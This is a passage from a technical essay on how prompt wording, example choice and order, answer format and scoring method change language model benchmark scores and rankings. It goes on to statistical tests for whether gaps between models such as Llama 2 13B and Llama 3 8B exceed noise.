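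Large models are steadier on some tasks than on others. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, the largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9% on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6. On judging whether a sentence is subjective or objective, it averaged 71.2%, with a standard deviation of 7.3.

### Why commonsense scores move less

The form of the answer may explain the contrast. A solved film review ends in "Positive" or "Negative", and the next answer has to be one of the same two words, so a model that tends to repeat recent words will often repeat a label. In the cloze formulation of HellaSwag, a solved example ends with the last sentence of some other story, which isn't among the options for the next question, so a tendency to repeat it can't change the model's choice. If this is right, the order and choice of examples should matter little when the tester scores full answers, but could matter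 a lot when the tester asks for a letter, because the same letter can be the answer to many questions.

The evidence for full answers is fairly good. Hoffmann and colleagues saw little variation between random draws on four benchmarks, though all of their models come from one family. *OLMES* contains a check on five models from different developers, using 1,000 PIQA questions and cloze scoring. One variant changed the wording slightly, for example from "Answer" to "Correct answer", and added a blank line. Another replaced three of the five solved examples, and the last did both. The scores, in percent, were:

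| Model | Standard prompt | New wording | New examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 69.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 77.5 | 77.2 | 77.7 | 77.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.5 | 77.8 | 79.3 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 79.3 | 78.8 | 80.9 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6 | 80.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 |

No model's accuracy changed by more than 2.1 points. That is much smaller than the swings on film reviews, but as large as many of the differences that developers care about.

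For letters, the explanation is plausible but untested. The same check included two sets of science questions on which some of the models did better with letters, and no lettered score moved by more than 2.2 points there either. But the researchers had picked examples whose answers covered the letters evenly, so the check could not show a bias caused by uneven answers. A proper test would ask for letters on CommonsenseQA after five examples that all have the answer "A", but none of these studies did this. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues tested a commonsense benchmark.

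Some results don't fit this explanation as well. On a test of facts such as a person's birthplace, where the answers vary from question to question, the smaller GPT-3 repeated one of its four example answers in 50.2% of cases, although one of them was correct in only 24.7%. So repetition isn't limited to fixed labels. It does less harm in multiple choice because the repeated answer is usually not among the options, but Social IQa has many short answers about feelings, and some of them could recur. The explanation also doesn't account for the effect of wording. With no examples in the prompt, XCOPA scores changed by six points when only the connecting words were different.

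### How the prompt affects the model

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced the labels in the solved examples with random ones, and accuracy barely fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text used as input and the overall format, rather than by teaching the model the task. When the possible labels were unknown, even using random English words as labels worked significantly better than using no labels.

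This fits Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation that the gain on Social IQa is large because its text is less natural. They also cite the random-label finding as consistent with the small differences between their draws. That finding is also compatible with the film-review results, because random labels still show the model both possible answers, whereas three positive reviews in a row bias it towards one.

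Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked at what happens inside a model when two prompts have the same meaning. At each layer, a model turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, its hidden state. Call the hidden states of the two prompts h₀ and h₁. If they are close together, the change in the log-probability of the correct next token y has an approximate upper limit:

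$$\left| \log P(y \mid h_1) - \log P(y \mid h_0) \right| \lesssim \lVert \nabla_h \log P(y \mid h_0) \rVert \times \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert$$

The first factor on the right is how strongly the log-probability responds to small changes in the hidden state, and the second is the distance between the two hidden states. An image classifier moves pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers, but in Llama 3.2 3B the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The upper limit grew with that distance, so it doesn't guarantee that the two answers agree.

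A high upper limit allows a large difference but doesn't show that there is one, so Liu and Chu also set the distance to zero at a chosen layer. This consistently made the output less sensitive to the prompt. The result supports their account, though we would expect removing the difference between two prompts to bring their outputs closer anyway.

They also ran twelve templates on 500 questions from each of several datasets, including CommonsenseQA, and measured how much of the variation in the next token's raw score came from the template and how much from the question. The template accounted for more in nine of eleven models. The effect on accuracy is smaller than this suggests, because a template that raises the scores of "A", "B", "C" and "D" by the same amount can change the raw scores a lot without changing which letter scores highest.

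Their comparison of edits is more useful to someone writing a prompt. In a 4-billion-parameter model, typing errors moved the hidden state the most, paraphrases moved it the least, and stray spaces, capitals and punctuation fell in between. Typing errors break words into unusual tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens as they were. This ranking is consistent with Hoffmann and colleagues' decision to correct punctuation by hand. All eleven models have 4 billion parameters or fewer, so the ranking may not hold for much larger ones.

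### Tuning one model's prompt more than another's

Because prompts affect accuracy, a comparison is unfair if testers search harder for a good prompt for one model than for another. In the PIQA table above, Llama 3 8B beats DeepSeek 7B by 1.5 to 2.3 points under all four prompts. But suppose DeepSeek's developer tries all four prompts on its own model, reports the best score, and runs Llama 3 8B only with the new wording. DeepSeek 7B would then wrongly appear better, with 80.9% to Llama 3 8B's 80.7%, even though both scores are real.

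Calibration can have the same effect on a larger scale. When Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-3 on classifying news topics without examples, the 2.7-billion-parameter version scored 63.2% with calibration, and the 175-billion-parameter version scored 43.9% without it. If only the smaller model were calibrated, it would rank well ahead of a model more than fifty times its size.

The data used to choose a prompt raises a separate problem. If a tester picks the prompt that scores highest on the evaluation questions themselves, part of the gain is luck on those questions. Picking it on other labelled questions avoids that, but uses more labelled data than the few examples in the prompt. Perez and colleagues raised this objection in their 2021 work on "true" few-shot learning, and Lu and colleagues agree that choosing an order on a development set departs from the few-shot setting. Order made a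 large difference on the tasks Lu and colleagues studied. On film reviews, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 averaged 78.0% across all orders and 89.8% with the orders that scored best against the correct labels.

Lu and colleagues propose a way to choose the order of the examples without labels. The model writes its own unlabelled reviews, and the tester runs every order on them and picks the one whose predictions are spread most evenly over the labels. This screens out orders that make a model answer "Negative" to nearly everything. On the same film reviews, it raised average accuracy from 78.0% to 80.2%, a small part of the gain possible with labels. The method would be hard to apply to cloze scoring, where each question has its own set of options.

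Lin and colleagues chose their scoring rule on the development sets of three tasks and then applied it unchanged to the rest, so that the other scores could not benefit from the search. XCOPA was one of the three, so its scores could have benefited. They also averaged over five random sets of examples. Prompts could be chosen the same way as the scoring rule, provided that every model in the comparison gets the same number of candidate prompts and the same questions for choosing among them. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend searching over prompt formats as researchers search over training settings, and reporting how much the results vary. This is sound advice for finding out what a model can do, but it helps in a comparison only if the search is equally thorough for every model.

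### Five fixed examples

*OLMES* skips the search and gives every model the same five solved examples for a benchmark, in the same order and format. The researchers chose the examples by hand from the training set, reading it from the start in batches of ten. They skipped ambiguous or offensive questions and those whose answer letter had come up too often, and they looked for varied topics. Then they ordered the examples so that the first five covered the answer letters.

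This is a sensible answer to several of the problems above. Balanced letters reduce majority-label bias, checking by hand removes faulty examples, and no developer can tune the prompt for one model. It also needs few resources. The limit is five examples, both to save computation and because earlier work suggests that more examples rarely change a score much. That holds for HellaSwag and PIQA in Hoffmann and colleagues' results, but Gopher gained another 3.2 points on WinoGrande and 2.2 on Social IQa between ten and sixty-four examples.

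Balancing the answer letters in a fixed prompt doesn't remove recency bias, because some letter has to come last. If the best order of examples differs between models, as it did on film reviews, a single order will suit some models better than others every time it is used. Of the commonsense benchmarks, the researchers tested small prompt changes only on PIQA, and their new examples followed the same rules as the old ones. They expect larger differences from random examples or unusual answer labels. They also say the standard isn't meant to accommodate models with unusual limitations, such as one that can only answer with numbers. That is reasonable for a general standard, but a low score could mean either that a model knows less or that it handles this particular prompt badly.

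## Repeating the comparison over many prompts

A standard like OLMES fixes one prompt per benchmark, so it gives one ranking of the models. An equally sensible prompt might give a different ranking. To find out how likely that is, a tester can write a set of prompts that all ask the same thing, rank the models by their scores under each prompt, and measure how well the rankings agree.

### Comparing two rankings

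The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. For K models and two prompts, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,(d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_K^2)}{K^3 - K}$$

Here d₁ is the number of places the first model moves between the two rankings, d₂ is the same for the second model, and so on. Suppose one prompt ranks four models in the order A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C. Each model has moved one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/60, or 0.6. Swapping only A and B would give 0.8, and reversing the whole order would give −1. With more than two prompts, the tester computes the correlation for every pair of prompts (66 pairs for twelve prompts) and averages the results.

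The OLMES check on PIQA in the previous section is a small test of this kind on base models. Pythia 1B, Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2 2B, DeepSeek 7B and Llama 3 8B ranked in the same order under all four prompts, so the rank correlation is 1 for all six pairs of prompts, even though individual scores changed by up to two points. The prompts were similar, and models next to each other in the ranking were 0.6 to 8.6 points apart.

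Switching from cloze scoring to letters changes the order far more. On CommonsenseQA, the rank correlation between the two formats is −0.1 for the five models in the earlier table of lettered and cloze scores. OLMo 7B is first with letters and fourth with cloze, and Falcon 7B is last with letters and third with cloze. Those five models show the contrast especially well, so the correlation for all fifteen in that comparison would probably be higher. Still, a set of prompts that mixes the two formats would mostly measure the effect of the format, so it makes more sense to choose one format first and then vary the wording within it.

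Some researchers use Kendall's τ instead, which is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch. In the four-model example, two of the six pairs switch, so τ is 4/6 − 2/6, or 0.33, while Spearman's correlation is 0.6. Values of the two measures therefore can't be compared directly. Kendall's W summarizes many rankings at once. It is 1 when every prompt gives the same order, and with many prompts it nearly equals the average Spearman correlation.

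*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) computed W for 16 instruction-tuned models on ten simple word tasks, such as writing a word that lacks a given letter, with about 240 paraphrased instructions per task. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54. On fifteen harder tasks, with eleven of the models and about 175 paraphrases each, W ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. In 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases produced mostly opposite rankings. This last result is less striking than it sounds because the researchers looked for the worst pair among more than 15,000 per task. They also scored each paraphrase on only 100 questions, so chance alone would reorder models of similar ability.

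None of these measures accounts for the size of the gaps between models. Two models that switch places lower the correlation by the same amount whether they are 0.1 points apart or ten. A low correlation can therefore mean that the prompt matters a great deal or that the models are nearly tied.

### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, separate the effect of the prompt from the difficulty of the questions. They ask a model the same questions under many versions of the prompt and record Y = 1 for a right answer and Y = 0 for a wrong one. The variance of Y then splits into two parts:

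$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{question difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\text{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{prompt effect}}$$

D stands for the question and P for the prompt. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right under every prompt, 20 wrong under every prompt, and the remaining 20 right under half of the prompts. Its average accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Whether the model answers correctly depends on the prompt only for the last 20 questions. Each of these has a variance of 0.25 across prompts, which averages to 0.05 over all 100 questions. The prompt effect is therefore 0.05/0.21, or about 24% of the total variance.

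Romanou and colleagues applied this to six open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, and Qwen 3 with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters) and two commercial ones (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5). Their changes to the prompts included typos, split words, personas, quotation marks or blank lines around the text, and paraphrases. The prompt effect made up about half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because each model answered each prompt only once, so any randomness in its answers counts as an effect of the prompt. They also depend on the mix of changes, and a set with fewer typos would give a smaller share.

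A single change to the prompt altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure counts any change, including two neighbors switching places. The average rank correlations between the original and the changed prompt are more informative:

| Change to the prompt | No solved examples | With solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks or new lines around it | 0.63 to 0.67 | 0.73 |
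| Spaces around punctuation, or split words | 0.87 to 0.91 | 0.95 to 0.96 |

With six models, swapping two neighbors in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.94, so the values in the bottom right are about what one such swap on most tasks would produce. If the top model falls to fourth and the three below it each move up one place, the correlation is 0.66, close to the values in the top left. A change like that would matter to a developer choosing between the top two models.

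The table below shows how many points four of the models lost on average. The researchers took the most harmful change in each group and averaged the loss over six multiple-choice benchmarks, without solved examples:

| Model | Typos and spacing | Quotation marks and other padding | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
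| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos hurt the commercial models about as much as the open-weight ones, so scale had not made models of that generation robust to typos. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it less robust than it is in normal use. None of the six open-weight models lost more than 1.2 points to paraphrases.

For a comparison of base models, the paraphrase and padding columns matter most. Typos affect how a model copes with real users, but a tester writes the prompt and can spell it correctly. The study covers none of the five commonsense benchmarks. Its multiple-choice tests are on exam questions, science, mathematics, logic and common misconceptions, and the models had to reply with a letter. Small changes to the prompt can matter more in that format than when the tester scores the full text of the answers.

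### Commonsense benchmarks under many prompts

Habba, Arviv and colleagues (*DOVE*, 2025) took 100 questions from each of 78 datasets, including HellaSwag and Social IQa. They combined six styles of option label, seven separators, six option orders, thirteen instruction phrasings, and prompts with and without solved examples, which makes 6,552 prompts per question. They tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and Mistral 7B. They counted a reply as correct if the option closest to it in meaning was the right one.

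OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. One of the six answer orders puts the correct ending first in every question, so a model that always picks the first option would score 100% with that order, whatever it knows. The range therefore doesn't measure how much wording matters. Zheng and colleagues produced the same effect on MMLU by moving every right answer to A. A tester who keeps the benchmark's balanced answer key will not see a range that wide.

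The average effect of each choice, taken over all the others, is a better guide. For Mistral, the phrasing of the instruction alone changed accuracy by up to 8 points. The best choice also differed between models. Greek letters as option labels gave OLMo its highest average but were third best for Mistral. Solved examples made the scores vary less on most datasets but had little effect on Social IQa.

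Habba and colleagues published all 250 million outputs, so anyone can calculate how stable the ranking of their five models is on HellaSwag and Social IQa. The result would apply mainly to chat models, since the paper's example files come from instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Mistral. With only 100 questions per dataset, each score has a standard error of up to 5 points, so some changes in the ranking would be due to chance.

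*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) tested models on the full validation set of CommonsenseQA, trying thirty different characters for one formatting character in the prompt. One instruction-tuned model, here called X, scored between 77.6% and 82.6%, and another, Y, scored between 65.0% and 81.4%. X was ahead with 28 of the 30 characters, usually by one or two points. Y was ahead by 0.3 points with a hyphen and by 3.0 points with an underscore. Y scored 65.0% with the question mark and at least 79.0% with every other character.

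So the ranking of X and Y is fairly reliable, even though Y's scores vary by more than 16 points. A tester who used only one character, chosen at random, would have had a 1 in 15 chance of getting the less common order.

In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen base models on other tasks, then tested them with five human-written templates for HellaSwag and six for WinoGrande. The generated text was scored by its overlap with the right answer. Sadrieh measured the gap between the best and worst template on each question, and compared the average of these gaps with the gap between the best and worst template on the whole dataset. If the templates that help on one question hurt on the next, the gains and losses cancel and the whole-dataset gap is much smaller. On average over eleven datasets, it was 54% smaller than the average per-question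 gap. It was about a third smaller on WinoGrande and only 15% smaller on HellaSwag, because a few HellaSwag templates did badly on nearly every question.

Averaging over many questions therefore protects scores from a poor template less on HellaSwag than on most of the other datasets. A poor template doesn't necessarily change the models' ranking, because it can lower all of their scores together.

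### Unstable models or unstable scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score answers. They wrote twelve templates for multiple-choice questions, varying the instruction, the option labels and the way of asking for a reply. They then scored four open instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) in two ways. The first was log-probability scoring over the answer options. In the second, each model wrote its answer freely, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether the reply was right, given the question and the correct answer.

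With log-probability scoring on ARC-Challenge, Gemma's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Changing the labels from "A:" to "(1)" completely reversed the ranking of the four models. With the judge, Gemma's standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper reports a range of 17 points with the judge, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and is probably a typo for 1.7.) Guessing among four options gets 25%, so Gemma's lowest score is much more likely to reflect a failure of the scoring than a loss of knowledge of school science.

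The average rank correlations between templates were:

| Benchmark | Log-probabilities, four models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The last column overstates the improvement because it adds three commercial models. On ARC-Challenge, these models scored between 94% and 96% and the best open model scored 90%, so a commercial model almost never ranks below an open one, and pairs whose order stays the same raise the correlation. The fair comparison is between the first two columns, which show a large improvement on ARC-Challenge and a smaller one on GPQA, a harder set of expert-level science questions, where the ranking under the judge was still quite unstable.

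Even the 0.92 depends partly on which models were compared. On ARC-Challenge, Llama averaged 82.6%, Ministral 83.5%, Qwen 85.9% and Gemma 90.3%. The average correlation would be 0.92 if three of the twelve templates put Llama ahead of Ministral and the order was otherwise the same. The judge may therefore have removed every change in order except the one between Llama and Ministral, which are less than a point apart.

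Hua and colleagues also had people check 600 answers per benchmark, from 50 questions under all twelve templates. Gemma's answers were either all right or all wrong for 86% of the ARC questions, 80% of the OpenBookQA questions and 52% of the GPQA questions. So some of the sensitivity comes from the model itself, more so on harder questions. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a carefully written program that recognized equivalent answers gave a correlation of 0.96, the same as the judge. Scoring seems to work as long as it can recognize the answer in whatever form the model gives it.

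Romanou and colleagues found changes in rank without using log-probability scoring; their models wrote out the letter of their answer. This need not contradict the findings of Hua and colleagues, who changed the instructions around the question, while the most disruptive changes in Brittlebench were typos in the question and quotation marks around the whole prompt. On paraphrases, which both studies tested, Romanou and colleagues also found that open-weight models were stable.

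Hua and colleagues' argument is hard to apply to base models, because all seven of their models were instruction-tuned to answer when asked a question. A base model may follow a question with another question or unrelated text, which leaves the judge nothing to assess. Solved examples in the prompt usually get a base model to reply in the right form, but then a simple rule can extract the answer and the judge adds little. HellaSwag would pose a further problem, because a model that writes its own ending will almost never write one of the four listed.

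By contrast, when Sadrieh scored each option by its log-probability instead of scoring the generated text, the gap between the best and worst templates shrank for all four models. Sadrieh regards this as a weakness of log-probability scoring, which can hide instability that a user would notice. For comparing what models know, it is more of a strength, because the question is whether a model gives the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones, not how well it phrases its reply.

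These findings are compatible if the problem is a mismatch between the scoring and the way a model answers. Scoring bare labels doesn't suit a chat model that tends to begin with a sentence, and scoring by word overlap doesn't suit a model that words the right answer differently from the reference. Cloze scoring of a base model has no such mismatch, which would explain why the order of the models on PIQA stayed the same. But that result covers only one benchmark and four prompts, and none of these studies ran twelve cloze templates on a set of base models.

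A judge is also a language model with its own prompt. Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and got nearly the same correlation, 0.96, but they didn't test rewordings of the judge's instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five paraphrases of the same instructions by having judges rate the answers of four models under each one. On SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, the average Kendall's τ between the resulting rankings was 0.18. On average, about two and a half of the six pairs of models switched order between one judge prompt and another, compared with three expected by chance. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third depending on the judge prompt. On the other four tasks, τ was between 0.64 and 1.00.

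The SQuAD result is weaker evidence against judges than it seems. SQuAD was one of only two settings in the study where judges' ratings agreed well across paraphrases, with an agreement score above the usual threshold of 0.61. If the ratings were consistent but the ranking was not, the four models were probably almost equally good at the task. The judges also rated replies from 1 to 5, which leaves more room for disagreement than deciding whether a reply matches a known answer.

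### Four ways to summarize many prompts

A tester with a table of scores for every model and prompt still has to turn it into one comparison. The results for models X and Y on CommonsenseQA show how much depends on this step:

| Summary | X | Y | X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over the 30 characters | 81.7 | 80.0 | 1.7 |
| Worst character for each model | 77.6 | 65.0 | 12.5 |
| Best character for each model | 82.6 | 81.4 | 1.2 |
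| One character for both: new line | 82.4 | 81.4 | 1.0 |
| One character for both: underscore | 77.6 | 80.6 | −3.0 |

The mean measures how well a model does under a typical prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend it to developers who are presenting a new model, because no single odd prompt can dominate it. The mean still depends on which prompts are chosen. Without the question mark, X's lead shrinks from 1.7 to 1.2 points. A developer could also raise a model's mean by filling the set with prompts in the style of its training data.

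The worst case shows how badly a model can do when the prompt is unlucky. Cao and colleagues argued in 2024 that it is more informative than the average because it is a lower limit on what the model can do. In their example, the chat version of Llama 2 70B scored 9.38% with its worst prompt, over 45 points below its score with its best. But the worst case depends on one prompt, and adding prompts can only lower it. If the set had not included the question mark, Y's lowest score would have been 79.0% and Y would have beaten X by 1.5 points. Someone who wanted X to win would therefore need to find only one prompt on which Y does badly. The worst case is useful to a company whose customers write their own prompts, but it is a poor way to compare what base models know.

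Taking the best prompt for each model answers the question of what the model can do after someone has tuned its prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend this for a developer who is building a single application and will use one fixed prompt. It hides how rarely a model does well. On one of their tasks, choosing a word that rhymes, Falcon 7B and Vicuna 13B tied for first place with 74% under their best paraphrases, but averaged only 17% and 15% over all of them. To capture both, the researchers propose a combined score:

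$$\text{combined} = \text{best} \times \big(1 - (\text{best} - \text{mean})\big)$$

For Falcon this gives 0.74 × 0.43, or 0.32. A model that scored 50% on every paraphrase would get 0.50 and rank above it.

The best prompt is also hard to identify. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked 20 prompts on five random samples of 200 MMLU questions. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rankings from different samples had an average correlation of 0.86, yet four different prompts came first in the five samples. For Mistral 7B, a different prompt came first in each sample. The strong prompts' scores were too close for 200 questions to separate them, so part of the winner's lead was luck. Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking the chosen prompt on new questions.

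Using one prompt for all models takes the least compute and is the easiest to reproduce, but it only shows which model is better with that prompt. How much this matters depends on whether the same prompts work well for all models. In *Mind Your Format* (2024), Voronov and colleagues compared formats for solved examples and, according to Hua and colleagues, found none that was consistently best across models. A benchmark's original prompt isn't neutral either. In a small test of OpenAI models by Mizrahi and colleagues, the original instructions beat the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. The gain was largest for the original GPT-3 davinci, the only base model in the study, at 21 points on average. A tester can also cheat with this method by trying several prompts and presenting the one that favors their preferred model as the standard.

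The best way to compare base models seems to be to report their mean accuracy over a fixed set of prompts, along with the number of prompts that give the same ranking. For example, "X leads by 1.7 points on average and under 28 of 30 prompts" is more informative than any single row of the table.

The main objection to using many prompts is the amount of computation. Cloze scoring of HellaSwag takes up to four runs for each of the 10,042 questions, so twelve prompts need about 480,000 runs per model instead of 40,000. In 2024, Polo and colleagues proposed a more efficient way to estimate the distribution of a model's accuracy across prompts. To estimate only the mean, Mizrahi and colleagues picked a random paraphrase for each question. One pass over the benchmark then gives an unbiased estimate of the average over all prompts, and they repeated it twenty times for more precision. The comparison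 is also fair if every model gets the same paraphrase for the same question. But a single pass doesn't show whether the ranking of the models changes from prompt to prompt. To calculate a rank correlation, a tester still has to score the models under each prompt separately, perhaps on a subset of questions.

Prompt sets are easy to produce. Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write theirs, and people then removed the 10% to 16% that were faulty. This cleaning barely changed the model rankings. With one task excluded because of a scoring error, τ between the rankings before and after cleaning was 0.95 to 0.99 for the mean, best and combined scores.

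### Choosing the prompt that wins

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, measured what happens to a leaderboard when developers can choose their own prompts. They studied embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can compare texts by meaning. The MTEB leaderboard tests each of these models with a single instruction per task, and developers can replace the default with their own. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested six models on eleven tasks, with about 40 instructions per task.

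With the default instructions, bge-large ranked fifth. When it alone got its best instruction on each task, it rose to third. A developer could cause this kind of rise without bad faith, just by reporting the prompt that worked best during development. When Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also gave every rival its worst instruction, any of the six models could rank first, including bge-small, which was last by default. They compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and publish the one that gives the result they want. Most of the models' published scores were above their median scores across the instructions.

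All six models were small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters, and a search system's response to an instruction may have little in common with cloze scoring. The same exercise on the OLMES check of PIQA changes the ranking less. If one model gets its best of the four prompts and all the others get their worst, DeepSeek 7B narrowly overtakes Llama 3 8B, as in the previous section, and Gemma 2 2B overtakes DeepSeek, at 79.3% to 78.8%. Llama 2 7B can only tie with Gemma, and Pythia 1B stays last by more than seven points. Choosing prompts selectively can therefore change the order of models with similar scores on PIQA, but it can't make a weak model rank first.

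A developer who can also choose the answer format can change the comparison much more. On CommonsenseQA, the April 2024 version of OLMo 7B scores ten points higher in the lettered format than Llama 3 70B, a model ten times its size, scores in the cloze format.

Evaluators can address this problem by fixing the prompts, format and scoring rule before anyone sees a score, and using them for every model. Publishing every model's score under every prompt would also help, because readers could then calculate whichever summary they trust and see whether the choice of summary changes which model scores highest.

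## Testing whether a gap exceeds the noise

Even with the prompt, format and scoring rule fixed, each score comes from a limited number of questions. Another thousand questions of the same kind would give each model a slightly different accuracy and could change which model scores higher.

### The standard error of a score and of a gap

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. The standard error is the typical distance between a model's accuracy on this draw and its accuracy on the whole pool. For a model that gets a share p of n questions right, it is

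$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Llama 2 13B scores 83.9% on the 1,000 HellaSwag questions that *OLMES* uses, so its standard error is 1.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 81.6% to 86.2%.

When the errors of two models are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

Dividing the gap by this number gives a z-score. If two models are equally good, z falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 in about 5% of comparisons, the usual threshold for calling a gap significant.

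### Llama 2 13B against Llama 3 8B

The table applies these formulas to the OLMES scores of two Meta models. Scores are in percent, and a positive gap means Llama 3 8B scored higher.

| Benchmark | Questions | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Gap | Standard error of the gap | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1,000 | 83.9 | 81.8 | −2.1 | 1.7 | −1.2 |
| PIQA | 1,000 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
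| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 74.9 | 76.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Social IQa | 1,000 | 65.9 | 70.2 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 74.0 | 73.9 | −0.1 | 1.8 | −0.1 |

Only the Social IQa gap has a z above 1.96. But with five independent tests, two equally good models would produce at least one such gap 23% of the time. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This raises the required z to 2.58, and the Social IQa gap falls below that. Averaged over the five benchmarks, Llama 3 8B leads by 1.0 point with a z of 1.2, which is too small to separate the two models.

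Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B nearly tie on CommonsenseQA because OLMES keeps each model's score from its better format. When both models use the same format, Llama 2 13B leads with cloze scoring (z = 2.3) and Llama 3 8B leads with answer letters (z = 3.2).

More questions would help on HellaSwag. OLMES samples 1,000 questions from any benchmark with more than 1,500, reasoning that variation from sources such as prompt formatting would outweigh the extra precision. If the 2.1-point gap held on all 10,042 validation questions, z would be 3.9. The cap makes sense for a table of forty models, but not when a developer has to choose between two.

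### Testing only the questions where the models disagree

The calculation above treats the models as if they had answered different questions. In fact they answered the same ones, so a tester with the individual answers can use a more sensitive paired test. McNemar's test looks only at the questions that exactly one of the models gets right. Let b be the number that only the first model gets right and c the number that only the second does. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form:

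$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

McNemar's test compares two models using only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong, because questions with the same result for both don't show which model is better. A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, computes the exact probability on that basis instead of using the chi-squared approximation.

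The accuracies alone do not determine b and c. Here are three invented ways in which Llama 2 13B could get 839 HellaSwag questions right and Llama 3 8B 818:

| Overlap | Both right | Only Llama 2 right | Only Llama 3 right | Both wrong | χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 686 | 153 | 132 | 29 | 1.4 | 0.24 |
| Moderate | 758 | 81 | 60 | 101 | 2.8 | 0.09 |
| Strong | 798 | 41 | 20 | 141 | 6.6 | 0.01 |

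The gap is 21 questions in every row. In the last row it comes from only 61 disagreements, which split 41 to 20, and 61 flips of a fair coin are unlikely to split that unevenly.

Pairing usually narrows the interval because models tend to find the same questions hard. If r is the correlation between the two models' right and wrong answers, Miller's formula is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

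If two models' accuracies have equal standard errors and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the paired standard error of the gap is 29% smaller than the unpaired one, the same reduction as from doubling the number of questions.

Published tables rarely allow a paired test because they list accuracies, not individual answers. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) notes that a paired error belongs to a pair of models, so it doesn't fit a table with one row per model. The fifteen models in the main OLMES table, for example, would need 105 paired errors. Releasing the individual answers solves the problem, and the Ukrainian study released them for all 19 of its models.

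For readers who don't have the models' answers to each question, Wang suggests estimating the paired variance of the gap as about p(1 − p)/n, half the unpaired variance. This rule of thumb raises z for Social IQa from 2.1 to 2.9, above the corrected threshold of 2.58, while z for the other four gaps stays below 1.96. But Wang demonstrates the rule on code and mathematics benchmarks, so it is only a guess for multiple-choice common sense.

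Even if the Social IQa gap is real, it depends on the format. Both OLMES scores for Social IQa come from asking the model for a letter. With cloze scoring, Llama 2 13B is ahead by 1.0 point, with a z of 0.5. Llama 3 8B is probably better at answering Social IQa by letter, but that is weaker evidence that it knows more about people.

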